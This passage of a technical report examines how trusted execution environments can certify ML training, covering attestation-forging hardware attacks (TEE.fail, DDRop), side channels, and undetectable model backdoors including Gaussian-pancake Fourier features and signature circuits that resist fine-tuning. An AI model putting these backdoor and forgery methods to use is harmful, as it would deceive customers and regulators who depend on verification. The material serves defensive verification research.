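The minimum firmware version a verifier accepts needs the most upkeep. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel examined 29 ways of attacking TDX and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's main security guarantee by letting an attacker either forge a virtual machine's attestation data or take over the TDX firmware completely. A machine still running the vulnerable firmware produces reports with valid signatures.

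Each chip series also needs its own minimum version. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the versions that fix one SEV-SNP flaw: 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 9004 series and 5 for the 9005 series. A verifier that set the minimum at 5 for every series would accept unpatched 7003 and 9004 chips.

Wilde and colleagues could rebuild few of the applications they examined, which suggests that the measurement check is often impossible. Without a reproducible build, the verifier can only compare the measurement with a number the developer published, and must trust the developer.

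The last two checks work best together. The generator can put

$$\mathrm{Hash}(\text{challenge},\ \text{public key})$$

into the field that the report leaves free, so that one report covers both. With separate reports, the trainer could answer the challenge with a fresh report from an honest machine and present the key with an old report from a compromised one.

### Stolen attestation keys

A report that passes all six checks can still be false if someone has copied the chip's attestation key. Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, copied SGX's attestation key using only software. It worked because Intel's processors briefly used protected data before they finished checking permissions. Intel responded with firmware updates and new keys.

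In 2025, researchers attacked the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the traffic. An attack called WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes on older DDR4 memory, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to the DDR5 memory of current servers. They built the equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

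Both attacks exploit a weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value, so someone watching the memory bus can recognise repeats. SGX on PCs varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB, and Intel dropped the variation to protect up to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues watched for repeats while Intel's own enclave was signing. From a single signature on a machine with fully up-to-date firmware, they recovered the key used to certify that machine's attestation keys.

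With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE. This suggests that a trainer with such a key could easily fake a random-number generator. The trainer would run its own program and sign a report containing the honest generator's measurement, the verifier's challenge and a hash of the trainer's public key. The certificate chain would lead to Intel's root, and all six checks would pass.

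If the protocol signs seeds instead of masks, a false TEE could still do only limited damage through dropout. A trainer testing a billion seeds per second for a day would cover about $2^{46}$ of them, far too few to find the masks that the neuron separation attack needs. The trainer could find a favourable data order this way, as it could if it were able to restart an honest enclave freely. Signing seeds would not limit the damage to privacy noise, because a false TEE could add none.

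The theft also undermines the evidence from GPUs. A protected Nvidia GPU provides its own attestation, but Chuang and colleagues presented one from a different computer as their own. Together with a forged TDX report, this let them run two applications, a notebook server and an interface to a language model, outside any TEE while passing both checks. The same method should work for training, so a trainer could alter the dropout layer or leave out the privacy noise and still show valid evidence from two manufacturers.

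Protecting Intel's signing enclave better wouldn't be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an application's SGX enclave, and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. A trainer who stole an honest generator's key this way could sign seeds under the generator's genuine certificate. The AMD keys were ECDSA keys, but switching to EdDSA might not prevent the theft, because EdDSA also multiplies a curve point by a secret number.

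### Memory that is out of date

A second gap in the memory encryption of server TEEs is that the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. An old encrypted value still decrypts correctly, and the program uses it.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used this gap to take control of protected virtual machines. Their interposer causes an error on the memory bus so that the memory module discards chosen writes, and it suppresses the warning that would otherwise reach the processor. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting assembly or development. Installing the board takes minutes and requires one visit to the server. After that, the attack runs entirely in software that controls the host.

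An earlier attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 interposer to redirect memory addresses and replay old data. It worked only on DDR4 (The Hacker News, 2025), and DDR5's redesigned commands block its method. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5 memory and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also works against server SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice.

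On TDX, trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. When the firmware tries to clear space for a new table, DDRop drops the writes, so contents the attacker prepared earlier remain. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in memory. This step succeeds every time, and De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that build on it.

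The first attack reads another customer's virtual machine. The attacker corrupts the machine's encrypted settings, which turns them into random-looking values and switches on debug mode half the time. Seven attempts would be enough in over 99% of cases. Once debug mode is on, the host can copy the machine's entire memory in readable form and restore the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

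In the second attack, the attacker starts a virtual machine with any program and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. The TDX firmware then issues a genuine report containing the false measurement.

TDX has two integrity modes, logical and cryptographic (Intel, 2026). Cryptographic mode adds a 29-bit check value to protected memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues read the other customer's machine only in logical mode, the default. Cryptographic mode prevents one machine from tampering with data encrypted under another machine's key, but it doesn't stop the forged measurement, because the attacker changes only a machine that uses the attacker's own key. A check value also can't reveal that data is old if the old check value is still with it.

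Against a randomness service, the first attack would expose the master seed and the signing key. The trainer could then predict every seed, subtract the privacy noise and sign values of its choice, all under an honest generator's certificate. The second attack would give a false generator a valid certificate, even in cryptographic mode. These consequences are inferred, because De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on virtual machines in general.

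Dropped writes could also make a generator repeat itself, another inferred effect. Many generators save an updated internal state after each call. If that write disappears, the next call starts from the old state and returns the same numbers. In DP-SGD, two steps that use the same noise $z$ and equally large mini-batches give

$$\tilde g_1 - \tilde g_2 = \frac{1}{|B|}\,(S_1 - S_2)$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums of the clipped gradients. The noise cancels completely. Deriving each seed from the master seed and the step number reduces this risk, because the generator then has no changing state to lose.

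Some attacks don't need an interposer. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious host can make AMD's security processor read stale data, so that a virtual machine loses its latest changes. The Fabricked attack tampers with how an AMD server routes memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that it has a 100% success rate, requires no physical access, gives the host full access to protected memory, and can forge attestation reports.

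XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack of this kind, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up, and the host can again forge valid reports. AMD had released its patches for a routing flaw in November and December 2025. Mior became public in September 2026, so a verifier has to keep its minimum firmware versions up to date.

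### Secrets that leak from a working TEE

Even a TEE with sound encryption reveals something about what its program is doing. The host schedules the program and manages its memory, so it can interrupt the program after a single instruction and see which areas of memory the program uses.

Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, copied decision trees, which are models that reach an answer through a series of comparisons, each sending the input left or right. They sent ordinary queries to a model inside a TEE and observed which way each comparison went. On SGX they used the processor's record of its last 194 taken branches. On AMD's SEV they ran the program step by step and tracked which memory pages it used. They reconstructed entire trees, including the thresholds, and found the weakness in three popular libraries.

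These models were already trained, so the effect on training is inferred. The choice of examples in DP-SGD looks particularly exposed. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes if each colour value is one byte, while a memory page holds 4,096. If the images are stored one after another from the start of a page, each image occupies a different set of pages. A host that sees which pages the program loads can therefore tell which images a step used, and the privacy guarantee loses the part that depends on keeping secret which images were chosen. The noise generator could also leak information, for instance if it takes longer to produce extreme values.

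Other attacks read the data itself. *SKYFALL* describes how software that controls an AMD host can read leftover data from the processor's cache, including parts of SEV-SNP virtual machines' state. An attacker who found the master seed there could predict the rest of the run.

### Connections to the wrong machine

The verifier also needs to know that it is connected to the TEE described in the report. Attested TLS combines an attestation report with TLS, the protocol most services use to encrypt their connections.

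In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found a diversion attack on Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which replaced the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The evidence identifies the program but not the particular server, so an attacker can send the connection to another machine running the same program. Sardar had previously pointed out that the draft fails to authenticate the server even if attestation works perfectly.

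In a relay attack, the attacker opens one connection to the genuine TEE and another to the customer, and uses the TEE's report in the second connection. The attacker can then read everything while passing messages between them. In a formal analysis with the protocol checker ProVerif, Sardar (2026) compared values that could tie a report to a connection, such as a random number from the customer or the server's public key.

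*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), an Internet-Draft from this work, argues that whatever ties the report to the connection must include a secret shared by the connection's two ends. The attacker shares one secret with the TEE and a different one with the customer, so a report tied to the first wouldn't match the second. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that if the report is tied to the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a stolen private key to relay it.

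The findings prompted a quick response. According to the draft's August version, the Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation was archived on 22 July 2026, and the vulnerable standard was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, rated the flaw 7.4 out of 10 in an advisory published on 29 July. Sardar (2026) knew of no attacks on protocols that send the report after the encrypted connection is in place.

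*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fix for existing services that requires no changes to the application or its certificates. The system attests that the server's temporary key for the connection came from inside the TEE, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

Signed seeds should withstand both attacks better than unsigned ones. An attacker in the middle can't alter a seed without invalidating its signature, and a diverted connection would lead to a generator whose public key differs from the one the verifier registered. The attacker in the middle could still read the seeds and predict the numbers, which matters for data order and privacy noise. If a service relied on the connection alone, without signatures, the attacker could also replace the numbers. These effects on randomness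 are inferred from how the attacks work.

### Whether physical attacks count

Chip makers and researchers disagree about whether TEEs are supposed to withstand interposers. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption does not protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, citing its own 2021 description of those limits. It did not plan to add either attack to the public vulnerability list. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

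De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. They also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation.

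The chip makers published the limits before these attacks appeared, and AMD sometimes does more than its policy requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and is outside the threat model, but AMD patched it anyway and provided a status bit that shows whether a machine has the fix.

In training, whether it is acceptable for chip makers to exclude physical attacks from their threat model depends on who might cheat. A customer who rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears a poisoned software package can reasonably accept the exclusion, because the package's author has no access to the server room. But a company that trains on its own servers and has to convince a regulator can open those servers whenever it likes, so the published threat model leaves out the party the regulator wants to check.

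### Patches and data-oblivious code

Patches work against software attacks if the verifier rejects unpatched machines. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors' internal code could change their memory encryption, so interposers will remain useful to attackers until new hardware replaces these chips. Intel recommends TDX's cryptographic mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It is worth turning on because it also blocks the route to another customer's memory demonstrated in DDRop.

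Data-oblivious code addresses the leaks through program behaviour by keeping the pattern of branches and memory accesses the same whatever the secret values are. General methods for hiding memory accesses are slow because they add many extra reads and writes. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for networks whose last layer has up to hundreds of thousands of outputs. Inside a TDX virtual machine, training with it was 13 to 470 times as fast as with a version based on Path ORAM, a general method, and one run fell from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

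The system runs on CPUs and suits one kind of network. Qu and colleagues exclude attacks that use timing, power consumption or rollback, and they don't guarantee that the compiler preserves the protection. Making a randomness service's shuffling and sampling data-oblivious is more realistic than doing so for a whole framework, because the service needs much less code. But data-oblivious code wouldn't stop TEE.fail. The signing code that Chuang and colleagues attacked on AMD already avoided key-dependent timing differences, and the repeated encrypted values still revealed the key.

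### Proof of who controls the machine

Since interposers require physical access, a verifier can also check who has the machine. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* proposes an extra certificate, in which the organisation that runs the machine signs the processor's unique chip ID. This ID also appears in the processor's attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. After the usual checks, the verifier compares the ID in that signed evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.

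Checking that the organisation has signed a machine's ID stops an attacker who steals an attestation key from a machine at home and pretends to be in a guarded data centre. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the home machine's ID, which the organisation never signed. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX and SGX. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the certificate it issued for that machine without waiting for the chip maker.

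Other systems involve different trade-offs. AMD can issue cloud providers their own signing keys, and Intel lets owners sign for their platforms, but each method works only with that company's chips. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip maker and the data-centre operator. It relies on a separate security chip or a virtual version of one, and Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that takes effort to gather, such as a visit by members.

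None of these methods helps if the organisation that certifies the machine is the one under suspicion. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. A trainer's certificate for its own servers therefore gives a regulator little assurance. Proof of ownership is useful when someone without a stake in the model runs the hardware. A randomness generator can run in another company's data centre because it only has to send a 32-byte seed per step. A TEE that adds privacy noise usually has to stay near the trainer's machines because it exchanges a gradient, often several megabytes, with the GPU at every step.

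### Several sources together

A builder can also combine generators on hardware from different manufacturers, using the same method as joint coin-flipping. For example, an Intel machine and an AMD machine each commit to a number before either reveals its own. The trainer then can't steer the master seed unless it controls both machines.

The benefit of using both an Intel and an AMD server depends on whether they fail independently. If each had a 5% chance of being compromised, independent failures would leave a 0.25% chance that both were. But TEE.fail and DDRop work on both Intel and AMD servers, so a trainer with physical access to both machines could attack them with nearly the same equipment. Putting the machines under different owners would help more than buying different processors.

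When random numbers only have to be unbiased, the verifier can supply the second source of randomness. The combined seed stays unbiased even if the trainer has forged all the hardware evidence, as long as the verifier sends its value after recording the enclave's draw and later recomputes the random choices. This helps much less with privacy noise, because a trainer that has broken into the TEE would still know the noise in advance.

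## Deciding what a valid certificate proves about a model

If the hardware is sound and a training certificate passes every check, the verifier knows that a particular program ran on particular data with fairly drawn random numbers. The verifier still doesn't know whether the model is safe to use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two backdoors that make a good test case, because fair random numbers prevent one and have no effect on the other.

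### A backdoor made only of random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a provider to train a model for approving loans. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. It sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

One way to build this uses random Fourier features, a simple learning method from 2007. The program draws random vectors $g_i$ from a bell curve and random shifts $b_i$ between 0 and 1, and turns each input $x$ into a list of features:

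$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$. Training keeps the vectors and shifts fixed and only finds a weight $w_i$ for each feature. The model outputs yes or no depending on the sign of $\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)$.

The dishonest trainer picks a key $k$, a vector with only a few non-zero entries. It then draws vectors $g_i$ for which $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 0.5 or 3.5. The rest of the training is honest. To use the backdoor, someone adds $k$ to an input. Every cosine then moves by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, so

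$$\phi_i(x + k) \approx -\phi_i(x)$$

All the features change sign together, and the model's answer flips. This works for any training data and any method of finding the weights, including those meant to make the model robust.

The vectors lie in thin parallel layers along the direction of $k$, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions they look like ordinary bell-curve noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient program that could tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data, would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists. If that assumption is right, no practical inspection of the weights can reveal the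 backdoor.

The key is easy to steal once someone uses it. Anyone who sees both the original input and the changed one can subtract the first from the second and use the difference on any other input.

### The backdoor in ordinary Python

The original paper contained no working program. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) provides one, written with the standard numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. The main test used inputs with 64 entries, a key with ten non-zero entries and 1,200 features. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

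Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the answers. The program had allowed $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ to be up to 0.1 away from its target, and these errors added up over 1,200 features. With a tolerance of 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% of answers, or 99.9% with a more exact way of drawing the vectors. Six statistical checks, three on the random vectors and three on the models' answers, found no significant difference from a clean model.

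Those checks are weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, since none of them searches for a key. The hardness proof applies as the number of dimensions grows, and Collins and colleagues warn that the sizes they used may be too small for it to hold. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives further training, or whether someone could tell from a log of inputs that the same vector was being added repeatedly.

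Another of their results suggests that this backdoor gives the trainer little extra power. Adding a random vector of the same kind flipped 48.9% of the answers, so someone without the key could probably flip most answers within a few tries. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a theoretical version of the same weakness, in which an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the trainer who planted the backdoor.

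Their own backdoor avoids this problem. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the trainer again changes only how it draws that layer. Adding the key to an input changes the input a great deal but leaves the output almost the same, which could help a harmful input pass as a harmless one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker without the key can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell a model with the backdoor from one without it.

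### Why a fair seed prevents it

A verifier needs the seed used to generate the random vectors, because the original backdoor stays hidden even when the trainer reveals the vectors themselves. The verifier can expand a registered seed into vectors and compare them with the ones in the model. A trainer who drew layered vectors has no seed that matches them.

The trainer can't get around this by re-drawing seeds. With the looser tolerance of 0.1, an honest vector is close enough to its target one time in five, so for a given key, all 1,200 vectors are close enough with a probability of about $10^{-839}$. There are only about $10^{77}$ seeds of 256 bits, and trying many keys as well wouldn't raise the odds enough. The same comparison stops the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. An honest first layer probably also has keys that would work, but nobody can feasibly find one.

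A fair seed doesn't make the model robust, however. The random-vector result suggests that a model with honestly sampled Fourier features would be just as easy to fool.

It is also unclear how far the danger extends to ordinary networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the hidden backdoors constructed in 2022 apply only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Training changes the initial weights of most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors would survive that.

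### A backdoor that needs no special random numbers

The other construction works on any classifier. The trainer adds a small circuit that runs alongside the original model and checks digital signatures. The circuit treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's output with the one the message specifies. Otherwise, it leaves the model's output unchanged.

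The attacker could hide the signature and the desired answer in a small colour image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, and a common signature takes 512 bits, so the signature and a one-bit answer would fit in the last bits of 513 values. This would change each of those values by at most one brightness level out of 256.

Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing the model's answers doesn't reveal the alteration. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature works for only one message. But someone who reads the network's weights or structure can detect the basic version of the alteration.

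Further training usually doesn't remove this backdoor. On normal inputs the circuit always rejects the signature, so its weights get no gradient and don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight then can't alter the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

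Fair random numbers don't help here, but a training certificate may, because someone has to add the circuit to the model at some stage. If the customer specified a plain network, a file with an extra circuit won't match the certified weights, but if the provider designed the network, the circuit may be part of the certified design.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this limit when they consider proofs that a trainer followed a prescribed algorithm. They note that such proofs also have to secure the random numbers. The verifier could supply them, the trainer could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. The proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. Their more serious objection is that the proofs cover only a provider hired for its computing power. Customers often hire a provider for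 its expertise, and a proof then shows only that the provider followed its own plan. They leave that case to future work.

One suggested precaution, a form of the randomised smoothing used for robustness certificates, doesn't rely on the training. It neutralises a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

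### Poisoned data and harmful code

A data hash identifies the file used in training but doesn't reveal what it contains. For GINN, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues explicitly assume that honest users supply the data and that it contains no malicious examples. If someone has already added falsely labelled images with a trigger, GINN will train the backdoor into the model and sign the result.

The remedies are only partial. Inspectors can at least use an early commitment to identify which file to examine, and a record of where each example came from to decide where to look first. Testing the finished model is less reliable. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues explain that one well-known detector needs a sizeable set of clean inputs and has worked only for fairly small triggers, and that retraining doesn't always remove a detected backdoor.

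Harmful code can pass in the same way. For example, an augmentation routine could stamp a small mark on one image in a hundred and change its label. The measurement would still correctly identify the program, the seeds would still be fair, and every recomputed step would match because the checker runs the same routine. Source-code reviewers therefore need to read the network's design and the data processing as carefully as the training loop, since the signature circuit could be in the design.

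### Hidden runs and altered weights

A trainer can also complete several honest runs and show only the best. Nothing in that run's certificate reveals the others.

Registering runs before the draw solves most of this problem, provided the certificate lists completed runs as well as abandoned ones. The trainer can still practise on unregistered runs, but doing so doesn't help it predict the registered seed. The customer should also test the model on data the trainer has never seen, which removes the part of the advantage that came from luck on a particular test set.

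Correct training doesn't protect the model file from later changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (both 2026) extended hidden backdoors to already trained image classifiers, so a customer can't count on finding such a change by inspection. If the TEE signs a hash of the final weights, as in GINN, the customer can hash the delivered file and detect even a one-bit change.

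The hash also changes for legitimate reasons. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster, and the quantised file no longer matches the certificate. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the customer has no file to hash. Both cases require evidence about what happened after training.

### Evidence for the whole life of a model

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence for language models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine with a protected Nvidia H100 GPU. For each operation, the system hashes the inputs and outputs and produces an attestation report containing the hashes, the operation's name and a challenge. The operations include preparing data, training, fine-tuning, quantising, running a benchmark and answering a question. A verifier can link the reports because the output hash of one step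 is the input hash of the next. The verifier could trace a chatbot's answer back through the quantised and fine-tuned models to the training data without seeing the data or the weights.

Large datasets don't fit in the virtual machine's memory, so the program has to read examples from a disk that the provider controls, in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply a hash of each example $d_i$ and its position $i$:

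$$H = \prod_i h(d_i, i) \bmod q$$

where $q$ is a prime number of 2,048 bits. A product is the same in any order. Including the position reveals a disk that returns example 7 when the program asked for example 12. The method requires the program to read every example exactly once.

The table gives their timings, with datasets read from disk. The baseline already runs inside TDX, so the increase is only the time added by the extra evidence.

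| Operation | Without the evidence | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| A 50-question chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| Answering one question with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
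| Computing statistics on a large text dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages, less than 11% for common operations, because they divide the extra time by the total time that includes it. Answering a single question is slow because the system has to hash the whole model first. A provider that answers many questions with the same model can spread the hashing time across them.

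The product hash shows which examples the program read but not in what order. The training report covers the network's design, the data, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into units. It has no separate entry for the random draw, so the verifier has to rely on the measured code to draw random numbers properly. A builder could add a registered seed to the settings, and the hash of the settings would then cover it.

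Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. They assume that the processor, the TDX firmware and the GPU work correctly, exclude side channels and physical attacks, and leave proofs for training on several machines to future work. For most operations they recommend a timestamp as the challenge, which shows when a run took place but not how many other runs the provider made that day.

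### Federated learning without secrets in the enclave

In federated learning, each participant has to trust the others to train as agreed. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by certifying each task separately. Its protected environment, called an exclave, guarantees that nobody can alter the program while it runs, but isn't designed to hide anything from the machine's operator. The only secret is a signing key kept in a separate security processor, so an attacker who reads all of the exclave's memory still can't forge a record.

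Each task produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. The tasks in a typical round are local training, adding privacy noise, combining the participants' updates and updating the shared model. An auditor links the records into a graph wherever an output of one matches an input of another. The graph lacks a step if a participant skipped the privacy noise, and the data hash changes if a participant changed its dataset between rounds. The auditor can also check that a participant's training data came out of an agreed cleaning program.

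Protection slowed training by up to 11% across six models, and it slowed the smallest network most. Filtering each participant's data for toxic text before training GPT-2 took 257 seconds, about 2% of the training time. Auditing a simulated run with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and required 162 MB of records.

The full design needs a change to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues couldn't make, so their prototype imitates the change with a security chip simulated in software and has somewhat weaker protection. They exclude advanced physical attacks on the hardware, and the system doesn't detect data poisoned before training.

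A signed record also proves only that the task ran at least once. A participant could run the noise task a hundred times, each time with genuine noise, and send on the result it liked best. Registering a hidden seed beforehand wouldn't prevent this in an exclave, because the operator can read the exclave's memory and could restart it until a good seed came up. The verifier would have to add its own random value after the registration. Privacy noise is still possible in this design, since each participant already has its own data and needs to hide the noise only from the others.

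### A worked review

In an invented case, a bank hires a provider to fine-tune an openly available language model with eight billion weights to sort loan applications. The bank supplies 20,000 past applications, including 3,000 it bought from a broker. The provider writes the training program. A TEE draws the seeds, an ordinary GPU trains the model, and the TEE recomputes a random tenth of the steps. The provider then quantises the model and runs it on its own servers.

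| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The training used this data | The signed data hash matches the bank's file | Accepted. Nobody has checked the broker's 3,000 records, so they may be poisoned |
| It followed this code | A reviewer rebuilt the program and got the attested measurement, but didn't read the provider's data-processing module | Accepted as the right program, but not as a harmless one |
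| There was only one draw | The log shows two registered runs. The provider says a power cut ended the first | Rejected as stated. The contract allows three draws, so the bank can accept two |
| The training used the drawn numbers | Every recomputed step matched within the agreed tolerance | Very likely for most of the run. Forty fully forged steps would escape 1.5% of the time, but a single one would escape 90% of the time |
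| These are the resulting weights | The signed hash matches the delivered file. The provider's servers run the quantised copy, which has no certificate | Accepted for the file, rejected for the copy in use |
| The model behaves safely | It sorted 96% of the bank's test applications correctly | Not proved. A model with either of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors could score as well |

The second draw is the bank's smallest concern because one extra draw hardly helps a dishonest provider. The original model is a bigger concern because, although the bank knows its hash, it has no evidence of how the developer trained the model, and fine-tuning may leave an old backdoor in place.

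The bank can close some of the gaps easily. It can quantise the certified file itself or ask for an attested quantisation, which added 39 seconds for a model of this size in tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues. It can also pay the reviewer to read the remaining module. If it can't trace the broker's records, it should leave them out and register a new run. Until then, it shouldn't let the model approve a loan without a person checking the application.
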